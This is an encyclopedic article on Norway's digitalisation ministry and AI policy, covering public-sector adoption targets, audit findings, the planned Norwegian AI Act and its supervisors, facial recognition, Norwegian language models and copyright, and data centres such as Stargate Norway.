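# Norway's Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance and national AI policy

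## The ministry and its push for AI in government agencies

Norway's Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance (Digitaliserings- og forvaltningsdepartementet) coordinates the government's policy on information technology, including artificial intelligence. It opened on 1 January 2024. Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of the Labour Party had announced it the previous October, in the Office of the Prime Minister's *Norway to establish new ministry* (2023). He argued that technology now affected all of society and required "knowledge, management and regulation", and that the state had to become more efficient. The new ministry took over three departments and about 130 employees from the Ministry of Local Government and Regional Development, along with responsibility for digital policy, the state's personnel policy and the offices of the county governors.

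Today the Department of Digitalisation Policy matters most for AI. According to the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Departments*, it supervises the Digitalisation Agency (Digdir) and the communications authority (Nkom), and handles the administration of the Data Protection Authority (Datatilsynet). Digdir guides public bodies in digital work and runs AI Norway, a national centre for responsible AI use. The government has chosen Nkom as coordinating supervisor under a planned AI law. Datatilsynet enforces privacy law independently of the ministry and runs a regulatory sandbox, where it helps selected projects work out how the law applies to them.

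Much of the state's AI work falls outside the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance because each ministry is responsible for its own sector. The Ministry of Health and Care Services oversees the hospitals, the Ministry of Finance the tax administration, and the Ministry of Labour and Social Inclusion the welfare agency. The Ministry of Education and Research handles computing power for research, and the Ministry of Culture and Equality handles language data.

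Karianne Tung, a Labour politician, became minister in October 2023. In a press statement published in Teknisk Ukeblad's *Dobling av KI-bruk i staten på halvannet år*, she called AI a core tool for renewing the public sector that could free up time and let the state put its people where it needs them most. When she left, Meese (2026) recalled in *Takk for innsatsen, Karianne* that she had also worried about Norway's dependence on the big technology companies. Torgeir Micaelsen replaced her on 11 September 2026. He had been her state secretary (a deputy minister) in 2024–2025 and then held the same post in the Ministry of Finance. He had also spent twelve years in the Storting, Norway's parliament, and served as working chair of a company that builds digital services, according to Olsson and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026) in *Opplysninger til NRK*. On his first day, he stressed that AI has many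 negative sides and needs clear limits, according to Digi.no's *Micaelsen tar over Digitaliseringsdepartementet*.

Two older documents still shape the policy. The National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, from January 2020, set out seven ethical principles for AI and 51 measures. The white paper "Data som ressurs" (data as a resource), from the 2020–2021 parliamentary year, set a national goal of using data to create jobs and economic value and to make the public sector more efficient.

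### The targets and the count

Tung gave the first target at question time in the Storting on 8 May 2024, when she said that 80 per cent of the public sector should have started using AI by 2025. The national digitalisation strategy for 2024–2030, the Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *The Digital Norway of the Future*, came out later that year. Its chapter on priorities, the Norwegian Government's *We will increase our efforts in prioritised areas*, sets a narrower target of 80 per cent of government agencies in 2025 and all of them by 2030. This target no longer covers municipalities, which run the schools and most elderly care.

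The strategy gives 43 per cent as the starting level and calls for agencies to use AI "as part of their task management". Its AI chapter does not specify how many employees must use AI, how often, or for what, so in practice whoever writes the survey decides what counts as use.

The ministry gets its figures from the state's own employer barometer (Arbeidsgiverbarometeret), a survey of state bodies as employers. HR managers answer it, according to *Kunnskapsgrunnlag om generativ KI i statlige virksomheter*, a study by Rambøll Management Consulting and Comte Bureau for the ministry. The survey's AI questions were narrow at first. The questionnaire in the Norwegian Government's *Statens arbeidsgiverbarometer 2024* asks whether the organisation has adopted generative AI, "ChatGPT or similar technology", to support HR work. The share answering yes rose from 19 to 41 per cent in a year, according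 to Digi.no's *KI-bruk er utbredt i statlige virksomheter*.

For AI use in everyday work generally, the barometer's figure for state bodies rose from 34 per cent in autumn 2023 to 70 per cent in the first half of 2025, according to Teknisk Ukeblad. That is still the latest figure for the state alone. It is ten points short of the 80 per cent target for 2025, but at that rate of growth the state may well have reached the target by December. Rambøll's *IT i praksis 2026* (2026) reports that three in ten organisations don't use AI, but it combines public bodies with private companies, so it can't show whether the state met the target.

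### What the auditors found

The National Audit Office of Norway (Riksrevisjonen) had meanwhile done a far more thorough count. *The use of artificial intelligence in the central government* (2024) covers 2018 to 2023, so nearly all of it predates the ministry. The auditors asked around 200 agencies and state-owned companies what AI they had. A second survey of 143 contact persons, 78 per cent of whom answered, collected details on close to 200 systems. The auditors also interviewed ministries and agencies, and closely studied four projects, at the Tax Administration, the Labour Inspection Authority, the Public Service Pension Fund and St. Olavs Hospital in Trondheim.

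Fewer than half of the agencies had any experience with AI, and fewer than one in five of the rest planned to start. Of the agencies with experience, 56 per cent had tried only one to three projects, and just over 10 per cent had tried ten or more. Agencies under the health ministry reported 111 systems, those under education and research 81, and those under finance 66.

The two surveys counted different things, so the audit's "less than half" and the barometer's 70 per cent do not establish a trend. The auditors used the broad definition of AI from the 2020 strategy, which includes simple rule-based software bots, and more than half of the systems they found used only simple models. But they excluded off-the-shelf tools such as ChatGPT unless an agency had adapted them or built them into its own systems. An agency whose staff draft letters in ChatGPT therefore counts as an AI user in the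 barometer but not in the audit. The audit also counts an agency with an old accounting bot, which the agency's HR manager might not think of when answering the barometer.

When the auditors asked what held agencies back, about half of the respondents in the detailed survey reported trouble with data access or quality, and around 40 per cent found it hard to protect privacy while developing a system. Many agencies were separately trying to answer nearly the same legal question about when they could use personal data collected for one purpose to build a model for another. The 2020 strategy had said that the government should review laws that stood in the way of useful AI, but nobody had carried out such a review. The ministry replied that the strategy did not call for a broad one, and that each ministry and agency had to judge its own needs.

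The auditors mainly criticized the ministry's coordination. The ministry told them that the government had carried out or begun most of the 51 measures, but it had never evaluated them systematically and had no overview of which AI systems the state was using. A working group on AI across ministries had existed since 2018, but the auditors thought it had mostly shared information. They called the ministry's performance "unsatisfactory", the mildest of their three grades of criticism, and recommended that it take a more active role, clarify the law and show agencies how to apply the ethical principles.

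Tung answered in a letter of 7 August 2024, and the auditors had no further remarks on it. During the audit, the ministry defended itself by citing the sector principle, under which it coordinates but each sector is responsible for its own AI. In an interview that spring, it said it now saw skills and guidance as a shared problem but was unsure how far it should involve itself in other sectors. The auditors noted that these had been central themes for years.

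The ministry is partly right, because it cannot rewrite the welfare agency's legal powers or order a hospital to buy a system. But it does not need power over other sectors to keep a list of the state's AI systems, evaluate a strategy or develop a common method for bias tests, which were among the things missing. The OECD, in an assessment the ministry had commissioned, likewise recommended a more strategic and coordinated use of AI in the public sector.

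To show what Norway was missing, the auditors cited an estimate by the consultancy Menon Economics that AI could free up work equal to 155,000 full-time jobs in the public sector. This estimate deserves less weight than the rest of their case because Menon produced it by asking GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023, how much AI could do in different kinds of jobs, then multiplying the answers by the number of people employed in them. The auditors reissued their report in October 2025 with a clearer footnote on how uncertain the estimate is.

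### A welfare agency and a tax model

NAV, which runs unemployment benefits, sick pay and pensions, uses AI in a way that has become more common since the audit. About 4,000 of its employees now use M365 Copilot, according to *Bruker millioner på KI, ingen vet nøyaktig effekt* (Rognsvåg, 2026). Copilot, Microsoft's assistant built on a large language model, works inside ordinary office programs and can draw on the organisation's internal documents. In two pilots, NAV found it most useful for drafting text, preparing meetings, working through documents and training.

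In this year's pilot, 70 per cent of participants said they saved at least one hour a week. In the 2025 pilot, more than half reported saving over two to three hours. The thresholds differ, so it's unclear whether the savings have shrunk. Both figures are employees' own estimates, and NAV has not calculated a total gain. If 70 per cent of all 4,000 users each saved exactly one hour a week, the total would be 2,800 hours, or about 75 full-time jobs. That would be worth having if the hours are real and people spend them on something useful, but it is far short of 155,000.

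NAV caseworkers may not use Copilot to process cases or to follow up the people NAV serves, so any time it saves benefits the public only indirectly. Any AI that NAV might build on its own data also faces a legal obstacle. The Data Protection Authority pointed out in January 2022 that NAV's legal basis for processing personal data was unclear, and this was still unresolved when the auditors reported in 2024. The Public Service Pension Fund, which is also under the Ministry of Labour and Social Inclusion, has a clear legal basis in its own act. The difference lies in legislation, which the digitalisation ministry does not directly control.

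The Tax Administration (Skatteetaten) can inspect only some of the deductions Norwegians claim in their tax returns. Since 2014 it has used a model, developed in-house, that estimates how likely each return is to contain a mistaken deduction. Staff use the estimates to choose which returns to check. Even a moderately good ranking lets the same number of staff find more errors, because they spend less time checking correct returns. The auditors concluded that the model had made inspections significantly more efficient.

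That is about the clearest gain in the audit, and it came from a system ten years older than the ministry and its targets. The system also benefited from the Ministry of Finance's work to give its agencies a clearer legal basis for processing personal data, help that NAV lacked.

The model only supports a decision, and a person still inspects the return. In all four projects they studied, the auditors found few tests for bias and no analysis of whether the system worked equally well for different groups. The project teams reasoned that everyone goes through the same calculation and that a human makes the decision. The auditors were rightly not satisfied with this. If a model is trained on past inspections that focused too often on one group, it will keep directing inspectors to that group. The inspector can clear a taxpayer whom the model wrongly flagged, but never sees the ones it wrongly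 passed over. The documentation was also thin and did not clearly explain why the developers had chosen one model over another.

### Guidance for agencies

Under the 2020 strategy, the Digitalisation Agency was to write a guide to responsible AI in the public sector. It published the guide in 2023, marked as still under development, and based it on the strategy's seven principles. These say that AI should respect human autonomy and control, be safe and technically robust, protect privacy, be transparent, treat people equally, and benefit society and the environment, and that someone must be accountable for the results.

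Some of this is easy to turn into office rules for generative AI, meaning tools that produce text, images or code. Staff should not paste personal data into a tool that isn't approved for it, and somebody should read the text before it goes out. Other parts are harder to apply, because an agency can't easily explain why a language model produced one phrasing rather than another, or show that the model treats people equally when they write in different dialects. The auditors found that the guide was general, gave little concrete help on how to follow the principles and offered no common method for finding bias. The 2024 strategy partly acknowledges this, saying that the principles "may appear general", and promises stronger guidance and a formal requirement that agencies follow the principles when they adopt AI.

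In the meantime, organisations write their own rules, such as NAV's ban on Copilot in casework. The director of KS Digital, the municipalities' association's technology company, told Rognsvåg that it has guidelines on what information staff may share with AI tools and a fixed rule that AI supports professional judgement and does not replace it. The ministry's own study, by Rambøll Management Consulting and Comte Bureau, covered how state bodies use and organise generative AI and ended with recommendations to both the employers and the ministry.

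### Whether adoption means better services

An adoption target with a deadline gives managers a reason to start using AI, and an agency that has never tried it can't know where it is useful. Asking agencies every year whether they use AI is also easy, while measuring the quality of a service is slow and expensive. If the concern in 2024 was that most agencies hadn't started and few of those planned to, counting how many had started was a reasonable first step.

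But it is hard to show that the target caused the increase. ChatGPT had become available in November 2022, and use was also rising in private companies. Hans Kristian Flaatten, a platform developer at NAV, said the agency had adopted AI agents because its developers strongly wanted them, not because management did.

Getting from adoption to services is harder still. In November 2026 Rognsvåg, a journalist at the technology site kode24, asked five public bodies what they had spent on AI for their own staff and what they had gained from it. *Staten bruker millioner på KI til egne ansatte* (Rognsvåg, 2026) gave the total for the year so far as 29 million kroner, and the follow-up three days later gave it as 31 million. Developers accounted for most of the spending. None of the bodies could give exact data on the benefits. The Digitalisation Agency cited faster development and prototyping. Norsk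 Helsenett, which runs digital infrastructure for the health service, was still testing uses and measuring the tools' effect and value. Flaatten said the most measurable result was satisfied employees.

Faster programming probably leads to better public websites eventually, and people's own estimates of saved time are weak evidence that the tools help. But a citizen would notice other things, such as how long a claim takes, how often the decision is wrong and how many people have to appeal. The adoption figure could reach 100 per cent without any of these changing, or stand still while one good system, like the tax model, made a large difference. Rambøll found that people remain somewhat wary of AI, particularly in public services.

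The government has changed its tone about what it wants from AI in government agencies. In the 2026 budget, the ministry wrote that the gains from digitalisation, AI and robots should be fewer employees or less need for new ones. In the 2027 proposal, the wording is instead about "responsible and value-creating" use and cooperation with the unions, according to Rognsvåg (2026), in *Regjeringen tar til orde for «ansvarlege» KI-kutt i staten*. State bodies must still adopt AI. The ministry argues that they can maintain their services without more staff by automating routine tasks, provided that they realise the gains. The agencies that kode24 asked could not yet say whether they had.

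AI Norway's funding has drawn the same complaint. The government has proposed 45.1 million kroner for the centre in 2027. Ruud (2026) wrote in *Hva skal KI Norge kunne vise til om tre år, Micaelsen?* that he could read what the money was for but found it harder to see what it should have improved in Norway once it was spent. Micaelsen has an early chance to answer in the new national AI strategy, which will replace the one from 2020. It is due in the first half of 2027, Jørgenrud (2026) reported in *Norges KI-strategi er fra 2020. Nå skal den skrives på nytt*.

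## The Norwegian AI Act and who will enforce it

The ministry wants to put a bill for a Norwegian AI Act (KI-loven) before the Storting in spring 2027. The law would implement the EU AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024 and has been phasing in since February 2025. None of the EU act is Norwegian law yet.

### How an EU regulation becomes Norwegian law

An EU regulation applies directly in member states, without a vote in their parliaments. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein take part in the single market through the European Economic Area (EEA), and the process is longer for them. They first negotiate with the EU over adaptations, changes that make the text work outside the union. The EEA Joint Committee, where both sides must agree, then adds the regulation to the EEA Agreement. In Norway, the responsible ministry sends a bill to the Storting, which votes on it. The ministry can draft the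 law and consult on it during the negotiations, as it did here.

The Storting has less freedom here than with an ordinary bill, because Article 7 of the EEA Agreement obliges Norway to take over a regulation as it stands. The Storting can accept or refuse the regulation and settle matters the regulation leaves open, but it can't weaken the duties the regulation imposes.

The EU AI Act is still at the first step, the adaptations. According to the ministry's note of 12 November 2026, reprinted in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1755 av 20. juli 2026* (2026), the regulation is not yet part of the EEA Agreement and the Norwegian law has no final date.

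The European Commission can investigate and fine companies that supply general-purpose models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Under rules from July 2026, it can demand access to a model and forbid the company to log how the Commission uses it. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening a formal case. EU institutions can't make binding decisions about people or companies in Norway, so the adaptation text must provide for these powers in some other way. In competition law, the EFTA Surveillance Authority does the Commission's job for Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The ministry expects little practical effect, because few or no Norwegian companies supply such models.

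The scope is also unsettled, because the EEA Agreement covers the single market, while the EU AI Act extends to policing, border control and the courts. Norway's human rights institution, NIM (2025), noted that the ministry thinks some of the rules may fall outside the agreement, which would in theory leave Norway freer in those areas. The regulation also refers to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which, as Europalov points out, is not part of the agreement.

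### What the draft contains

The EU AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring and the manipulation of vulnerable groups. High-risk systems must meet strict requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. For limited-risk systems, such as chatbots, the main duty is to inform users. Most other systems carry no specific duties.

A system can be high-risk in two ways, according to *The EU AI Act* by the law firm BAHR. It can be a safety component in a product that already needs independent certification, such as a lift or a medical device, or a company or agency can use it in one of eight sensitive areas, which include hiring, education, border control and access to essential services. Systems that only do a narrow procedural task are exempt, unless they profile people. The Tax Administration's model for finding mistaken deductions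 would probably not count as high-risk, because the regulation's preamble excludes tax authorities' administrative work from the law enforcement category. If so, the new law would do little about the missing bias tests that the National Audit Office criticised.

The ministry's draft of 30 June 2025 is short because it makes the EU's AI Act apply directly as Norwegian law. NIM supported this method, which Norway had already used for the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation. The ministry also proposed ratifying the Council of Europe's AI convention. Norway mostly has enforcement left to decide, and the draft leaves a good deal of that for later. Section 3 lets the government decide by regulation how the supervisors are organised, and section 7 does the same for sandboxes.

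A company that uses a banned AI system risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Breaking the transparency rules carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent. Each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies, and the ministry proposed to do so. The welfare agency, NAV, agreed in its *Høringssvar fra Arbeids- og velferdsdirektoratet til ny lov om kunstig intelligens* (2025), but wanted ceilings closer to the €1.5 million maximum for the EU's own institutions. It pointed to the old objection that a small municipality might have to cut other security work to pay a fine.

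The draft also provides for coercive fines, which accrue until the offender complies, but not for criminal penalties. Nkom (2025) and NAV both asked the ministry to reconsider that omission. NAV argued that a company can pass a fine on to its customers. Nkom thought the threat of prison would make managers take the rules seriously, though it might also scare companies away from useful technology.

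The ministry also asked whether there should be a time limit for imposing fines. NAV suggested five years, or ten for banned systems, arguing that once an agency has removed an old system, it is very difficult to find out whom an error affected. That problem is real, but it is at least as good an argument for making agencies keep better records as it is for a time limit.

Another open question was whether the law should apply on the continental shelf, where Norway produces its oil and gas. Nkom warned that if it didn't, operators could use high-risk AI offshore without the safeguards required on land.

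### Nkom's role

Nkom regulates telecoms and had no general responsibility for AI. In August 2024 DFØ, the government's agency for public management, recommended Nkom as AI supervisor, according to Digi.no's *Nkom foreslått som regulatør av kunstig intelligens* (2024). The Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance's *Paving the way for safe and innovative use of AI in Norway* (2025) announced in March 2025 that the government had decided Nkom would be the national coordinating supervisor and the contact point for the EU.

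Three months later, *Norway's new AI Act*, by the law firm Simonsen Vogt Wiig, described Nkom as "proposed". The ministry's consultation letter, in the version the doctors' association Legeforeningen sent its members, again says that the government "has decided". Both descriptions are correct, because the government has chosen Nkom but the law that would give it the role doesn't exist yet. Nkom can explain the coming rules, as it does on its website, but it can't inspect or fine anyone under them.

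It would not supervise everything itself either. According to Nkom's response, the draft divides high-risk systems as follows:

| Where the high-risk system is used | Supervisor under the draft |
|---|---|
| Products such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices | The authority that already supervises the product |
| Law enforcement, migration, courts and democratic processes, including biometrics in these areas | Data Protection Authority |
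| Financial institutions | Finanstilsynet, the financial regulator |
| Critical infrastructure, education, employment and essential services | Nkom |

NAV counted at least 12 supervisory authorities that could be involved. It feared they would interpret the same rules differently, and suggested giving Nkom the power to instruct the others. NAV has an interest of its own, because systems that assess people's right to benefits are high-risk and would come under Nkom's supervision.

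Nkom questioned whether so many agencies could realistically build expert AI teams, since they might compete for the same few specialists. It accepted that sector regulators know their industries best, but was open to taking on more itself, especially at the start. Nkom thought the worst case would be coordinating sector regulators that lacked the staff or skills to supervise. A coordinator without the power to instruct could easily end up mostly sharing information, like the ministries' working group on AI.

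A similar problem affects the companies that will test high-risk systems before they go on sale. Norsk akkreditering, the national accreditation body, would judge whether these companies are competent, but each sector authority would then approve them for its own field. Nkom preferred a single approving authority. For rules on electromagnetic interference, two authorities already share this job, so a testing company must send two applications and two annual reports for the same directive.

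Another dispute was about Nkom's independence. Nkom answers to the ministry, which also wants every state agency to use AI. The ministry thought the regulation itself protected supervisors' independence well enough, and Nkom and NAV agreed. Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet (2025), the equality and anti-discrimination ombud, wanted Nkom's independence strengthened. The consumer council, Forbrukerrådet (2025), insisted on an independent supervisor and an independent appeals body. The ministry had already partly met these demands by proposing that appeals go to the coming appeals board for electronic communications rather than to any ministry. NAV warned that a working appeals body would cost more than planned.

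### AI Norway and the two sandboxes

The government announced AI Norway in March 2025, together with Nkom's role, as a new and larger group of experts within the Digitalisation Agency. Its job is to give advice, promote responsible use of AI, and connect public bodies, companies and researchers. It does not supervise anyone. It will also have an AI sandbox where Norwegian businesses, especially small ones and start-ups, can develop, train and test systems.

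The EU AI Act requires each country to have a sandbox of this kind. The Data Protection Authority's existing sandbox covers privacy law, so projects there get no ruling on their duties under the Act. In the new type of sandbox, a company that follows the authorities' guidance in good faith can't be fined under the Act, although it must still pay for any damage it causes. Article 59 also allows some projects in the public interest to reuse personal data collected for other purposes, on strict conditions. Many Norwegian agencies have been held up by the question of whether they can reuse data this way, so they may gain more from the new sandbox than start-ups.

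NAV's experience of the Data Protection Authority's sandbox was mixed. It wrote that getting in could be hard, and that projects took a lot of resources and were not always flexible. It asked for a fast track for small systems. It also worried that answers from the earliest projects would become precedent, though they were given before anyone understood the law well. The draft doesn't settle how the two sandboxes should work together, and a project that uses personal data will probably need help with both sets of rules.

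### The dispute over facial recognition

The ministry received close to 150 responses before and around the deadline of 30 September 2025. *Høringssvar*, from the tech industry group TEK Norge, supported the aim of combining responsible use with innovation. The sharpest demands were about remote biometric identification. Biometric Update's *Norway's data privacy watchdog seeks ban on remote biometric identification* describes this as technology that identifies people without their participation, usually at a distance. The typical example is cameras that recognise faces in a crowd.

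The EU AI Act bans the police from using biometric recognition in real time in public places, except for purposes such as finding missing people and preventing terrorist attacks. Each country decides whether to allow these exceptions, and Article 5(5) lets it pass stricter rules. The Data Protection Authority called for a national ban, according to MLex's *Norway's DPA proposes stronger safeguards in AI Law, ban on biometric recognition* (2025). The equality ombud wanted a general ban on real-time use, and the consumer council wanted a ban that would cover businesses in particular.

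The argument for a ban is that the technology has to scan everyone to find one person. If it wrongly matches one face in a thousand, it will flag about 100 innocent people in a crowd of 100,000. In a later response, the equality ombud added that the technology is often less accurate for minorities, so they would suffer more of the mistakes (Likestillings- og diskrimineringsombudet, 2026). An argument against a ban is that the police may want to compare a picture of an unknown suspect with stored images after a crime, which is less intrusive than watching a crowd live.

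That use is the subject of a separate proposal to change the police register law. The digitalisation ministry does not control the proposal, which would require prior approval for some searches. Tekna (2026), a union for graduates in science and technology, objected that the requirement covers only targeted searches for suspects or convicted people, with a wide and unclear exception for "initial identification". Much of what the police do today would fall outside the requirement. A complete national ban would therefore conflict with a policy another part of the government is already pursuing.

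The Data Protection Authority also wanted Norway to adopt the whole EU AI Act, including the parts that the EEA Agreement doesn't cover, so that people have the same protection everywhere. This would affect the Authority's own role, because the draft makes it responsible for policing, migration and the courts, and Nkom noted that this depends on whether those areas are relevant to the EEA. If Norway left them out, people would lose the Act's protection in the areas where the state has the most power over them.

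NAV supported a flexible law that would let the government fill in details by regulation as agencies gained experience. It also asked for a fixed date for reviewing how supervision was organised. Norway could meet both requests and still ban remote biometric identification. But with this flexibility, the ministry, rather than the Storting, would decide more of how the law works.

### What the Storting asked for

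The Storting discussed the EU AI Act well before there was a draft Norwegian act. In 2023, six members from Høyre, the Conservative Party, put forward 20 proposals on AI. *Innst. 228 S (2023–2024)* records how the parties on the Storting's local government committee responded. Only Høyre backed a proposal for the government to assess how well the EU AI Act suited Norway and how to introduce it as fast as possible.

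Høyre and the left-wing party Rødt together asked for closer cooperation between supervisors, Norwegian influence on the EU's technical standards, and a review of laws that are unclear about AI. The auditors criticised the lack of such a review later that year. Høyre also wanted an independent AI council that could in time become a supervisor of algorithms. Rødt and the Socialist Left Party (SV) saw no need for one, since Norway already had a technology council, Teknologirådet. The Progress Party wanted common rules with Norway's allies.

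SV had earlier gone much further, proposing in Stortinget's *Innst. 152 S (2023–2024)* that public bodies stop adopting new commercial AI tools until there were rules for them, and that companies be required to have a licence to collect and use data. In January 2024 the majority rejected SV's related request for a white paper on AI.

On 7 March 2024 the committee recommended that the Storting reject all 20 of Høyre's proposals. Labour and the Centre Party argued that the government was already dealing with them. These two parties and the Progress Party, which backed none of the proposals, held 97 of the 169 seats, so none of the proposals would have passed if the three parties voted in the chamber as they had in the committee.

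### From late summer 2026 to spring 2027

In January 2024, Tung replied to the committee that the government was working to apply the regulation in Norway at the same time as in the EU. In March 2025 she said that Norway was "on the same starting line as the rest of the EU", with a law due to take effect in late summer 2026. By 2 August 2026 that plan had failed. Tung told the news agency NTB that she now hoped to present a bill in spring 2027, but this depended on the negotiations with the EU, according to Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026). BAHR thinks the law is unlikely to be in force before the middle of 2027.

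Part of the reason is that the EU changed its rules. Its simplification package for AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The package postpones the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for products. According to the business association Dansk Industri, it also reduces overlap with other laws, bans certain manipulated content and eases the burden on medium-sized companies. A Norwegian bill in spring 2026 would have copied deadlines that were about to change, so waiting made some sense.

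Tung promised a consultation on these changes in autumn 2026, but there was no sign by early December that it had opened. The consultation on the original draft lasted three months. If this one does too, the ministry won't have all the responses until March at the earliest, which leaves little time to finish a bill in the spring. The ministry controls the consultation, unlike the talks with the EU, and Micaelsen is now responsible for it.

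Norway's delay mainly affects the rules that the EU already enforces, such as the bans from February 2025 and the transparency duties from August 2026. It matters less for high-risk systems, since a Norwegian law in the second half of 2027 could still arrive before the EU's own requirements for them apply.

Tung replied that AI in Norway is still regulated in the meantime. She told NTB that privacy law, the penal code and the copyright act are technology-neutral and therefore apply to AI. That is true, and these laws are enough for many harms, such as fraud committed with AI. But they mostly deal with what people do with data or to each other, and they contain no general duty to tell users that they are talking to a machine.

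Suppose a Norwegian sports shop with a turnover of 200 million kroner launches a chatbot in autumn 2026 to answer customers' questions. If the shop serves only customers in Norway, it must follow privacy law when handling their messages, and it can't mislead them in its marketing. But the EU AI Act doesn't require it to tell them that the chatbot is AI, and Nkom couldn't act if it didn't.

Then the shop opens a Swedish website with the same chatbot. The EU AI Act now applies because people in the EU use the system's output, even though the shop has no office there. If a supplier built the chatbot for the shop but the shop offers it under its own name, the shop may count as the provider, which has heavier duties. It must make sure Swedish customers know they are dealing with AI. Otherwise it risks a fine. For a smaller company, the maximum is the lower of the two ceilings, which here is 3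 per cent of turnover (6 million kroner). If the shop later uses the system to screen job applicants in Sweden, the high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027. For applicants in Norway, the date depends on the Joint Committee and the Storting.

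## Research funding, Norwegian language models and data centres

In September 2023, a few months before the ministry opened, the government promised at least one billion kroner for AI research over five years. The Research Council of Norway (Forskningsrådet), which belongs to the Ministry of Education and Research, not the digitalisation ministry, distributes the money. The government wanted research on how AI affects society, on the technology itself, and on how companies and public bodies can use it.

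In June 2025 the Research Council selected six national AI centres. TRUST, at the University of Oslo, works on trustworthy AI. SURE-AI, at the research institute Simula, works on sustainable, risk-averse and ethical AI. MishMash, also at the University of Oslo, studies AI and creativity. AI LEARN, in Bergen, focuses on learning, and AID, at the technical university NTNU in Trondheim, focuses on AI for decisions. The sixth centre works on embodied AI, such as robots. Judging by their subjects, two of the six mainly study whether people can rely on AI.

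### Language models and copyright

The large American models are trained mostly on English text. Plenty of Bokmål text is also available, but there is less in Nynorsk, the smaller of the two written standards of Norwegian, and very little in Sami. Companies have little commercial reason to fix this for so few users, which is the main argument for the state doing it. The Research Council (Forskningsrådet) has also made an economic argument, writing in a report to the Ministry of Education and Research that access to computing power and foundation models, the general models on which others build, helps to open new commercial opportunities.

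Researchers at the University of Oslo and NTNU have built Norwegian language models, and so has the National Library, which answers to the Ministry of Culture and Equality. The library has digitised a large part of everything published in Norwegian, much of it still under copyright. In 2024, in a project called Mímir, the library and the two universities trained similar models with and without copyrighted texts and compared them on Norwegian tasks. Newspapers and non-fiction improved the models, but fiction didn't. The government has since given the library the job of training national models and making them available.

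Writers whose work improves the models want a say in its use and want to be paid. On 26 March 2026, two members of the Socialist Left Party (SV), Høyer-Berntsen and Fiskaa (2026), took up their case in *Representantforslag 249 S (2025–2026)*, which puts eight proposals to the Storting. Developers would need the rights holder's consent to train on a copyrighted work, and would have to disclose fully the data and works they used. Authors would get reasonable payment, possibly through collective licences, and a Norwegian or Nordic register would list the works used. The government would also look into a right to opt out, strengthen enforcement, write a strategy for AI and culture, and require clear labels on AI-generated content.

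The first proposal is hard to reconcile with the one about opting out. If developers need consent, an author who does nothing is already protected. An opt-out only matters where the law allows training without consent, and it leaves the author responsible for objecting. Høyer-Berntsen and Fiskaa want consent to be the main rule, so the opt-out is presumably for exceptions, but they don't say what those would be.

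Collective licences look like the most practical of the eight demands. The National Library can't negotiate with every journalist and textbook author in the country. Without a collective scheme, a consent rule would probably hurt the makers of small Norwegian models more than the makers of large foreign ones, who can afford lawyers and have already trained on a great deal of text. Two of the other demands overlap with the EU AI Act, which requires a public summary of the training data for general-purpose models and requires some AI-generated content to be marked. SV's disclosure rule would require more than a summary.

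### Registration and the 2025 data centre strategy

Data centres are the part of this field where the digitalisation ministry has its own powers. Norway had no law specifically about them until 1 January 2025, when a new Electronic Communications Act and a data centre regulation took effect. Anyone who sells data centre services, or runs a centre with a subscribed capacity above 0.5 megawatts, must now register with Nkom before starting up. Existing operators had until 1 July 2025 to register. Registrants must give the centre's location, the services offered, the size of their power subscription, certain public clients, and an estimate of the power used to mine cryptocurrency. They must also report incidents and keep the centre adequately secure, including through risk assessments, emergency plans and exercises.

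Registration with Nkom is "not an approval scheme", according to Nkom's slides, published by Datacenter Forum. The municipality decides whether anyone can build on a site, and the grid companies must offer a connection to everyone who asks. By 5 January 2026 the register contained 88 data centres, 54 run by commercial operators and 34 by organisations for their own use, according to Stortinget's *Innst. 140 S (2025–2026)* (2026).

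A strategy from the Norwegian Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance, *The data centre industry*, followed in 2025 and was friendly to the industry. The ministry wanted Norway to be attractive to data centres that create value, improve security and safeguard Norwegian interests, under "predictable and appropriate framework conditions". It said the most critical digital services should run from centres in Norway or allied countries, and that centres should use renewable power, take up little land and reuse their heat where realistic. The government would work to prevent cryptocurrency mining but otherwise let the market decide how many centres Norway got. The ministry argued that using Norwegian power for data centres at home was better than selling it abroad.

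### Stargate Norway

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* announced the best-known project in July 2025, a data centre near Narvik, in the far north, where hydropower is cheap and the air is cold. Nscale, a British company that rents out computing power, would design and build it. Nscale and the Norwegian industrial group Aker each expected to own half. The plan was for 230 MW of capacity, with an ambition to add another 290 MW, and for 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI would be one of the first customers, and Norwegian start-ups and researchers would get priority access.

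The state had no share in the planned company. It helped by requiring only registration instead of a licence, obliging grid companies to connect customers, and giving political support. Tung defended the site to the Storting in December 2025, arguing that Norwegian and European customers would be able to buy computing power there. She also praised a ten-year agreement in which the owners guaranteed 100 million kroner for AI expertise at UiT, a university in northern Norway.

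In April 2026 Microsoft took OpenAI's place at the Stargate Norway data centre. OpenAI had negotiated for capacity but never concluded a deal with Nscale, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). Microsoft agreed to rent more than 30,000 additional chips, on top of an earlier $6.2 billion commitment there. OpenAI will still use some of the capacity but will lease it through Microsoft, as Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* reported. The new rental starts in 2027, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?*, which names Nscale as the site's owner. Aker is an owner of Nscale.

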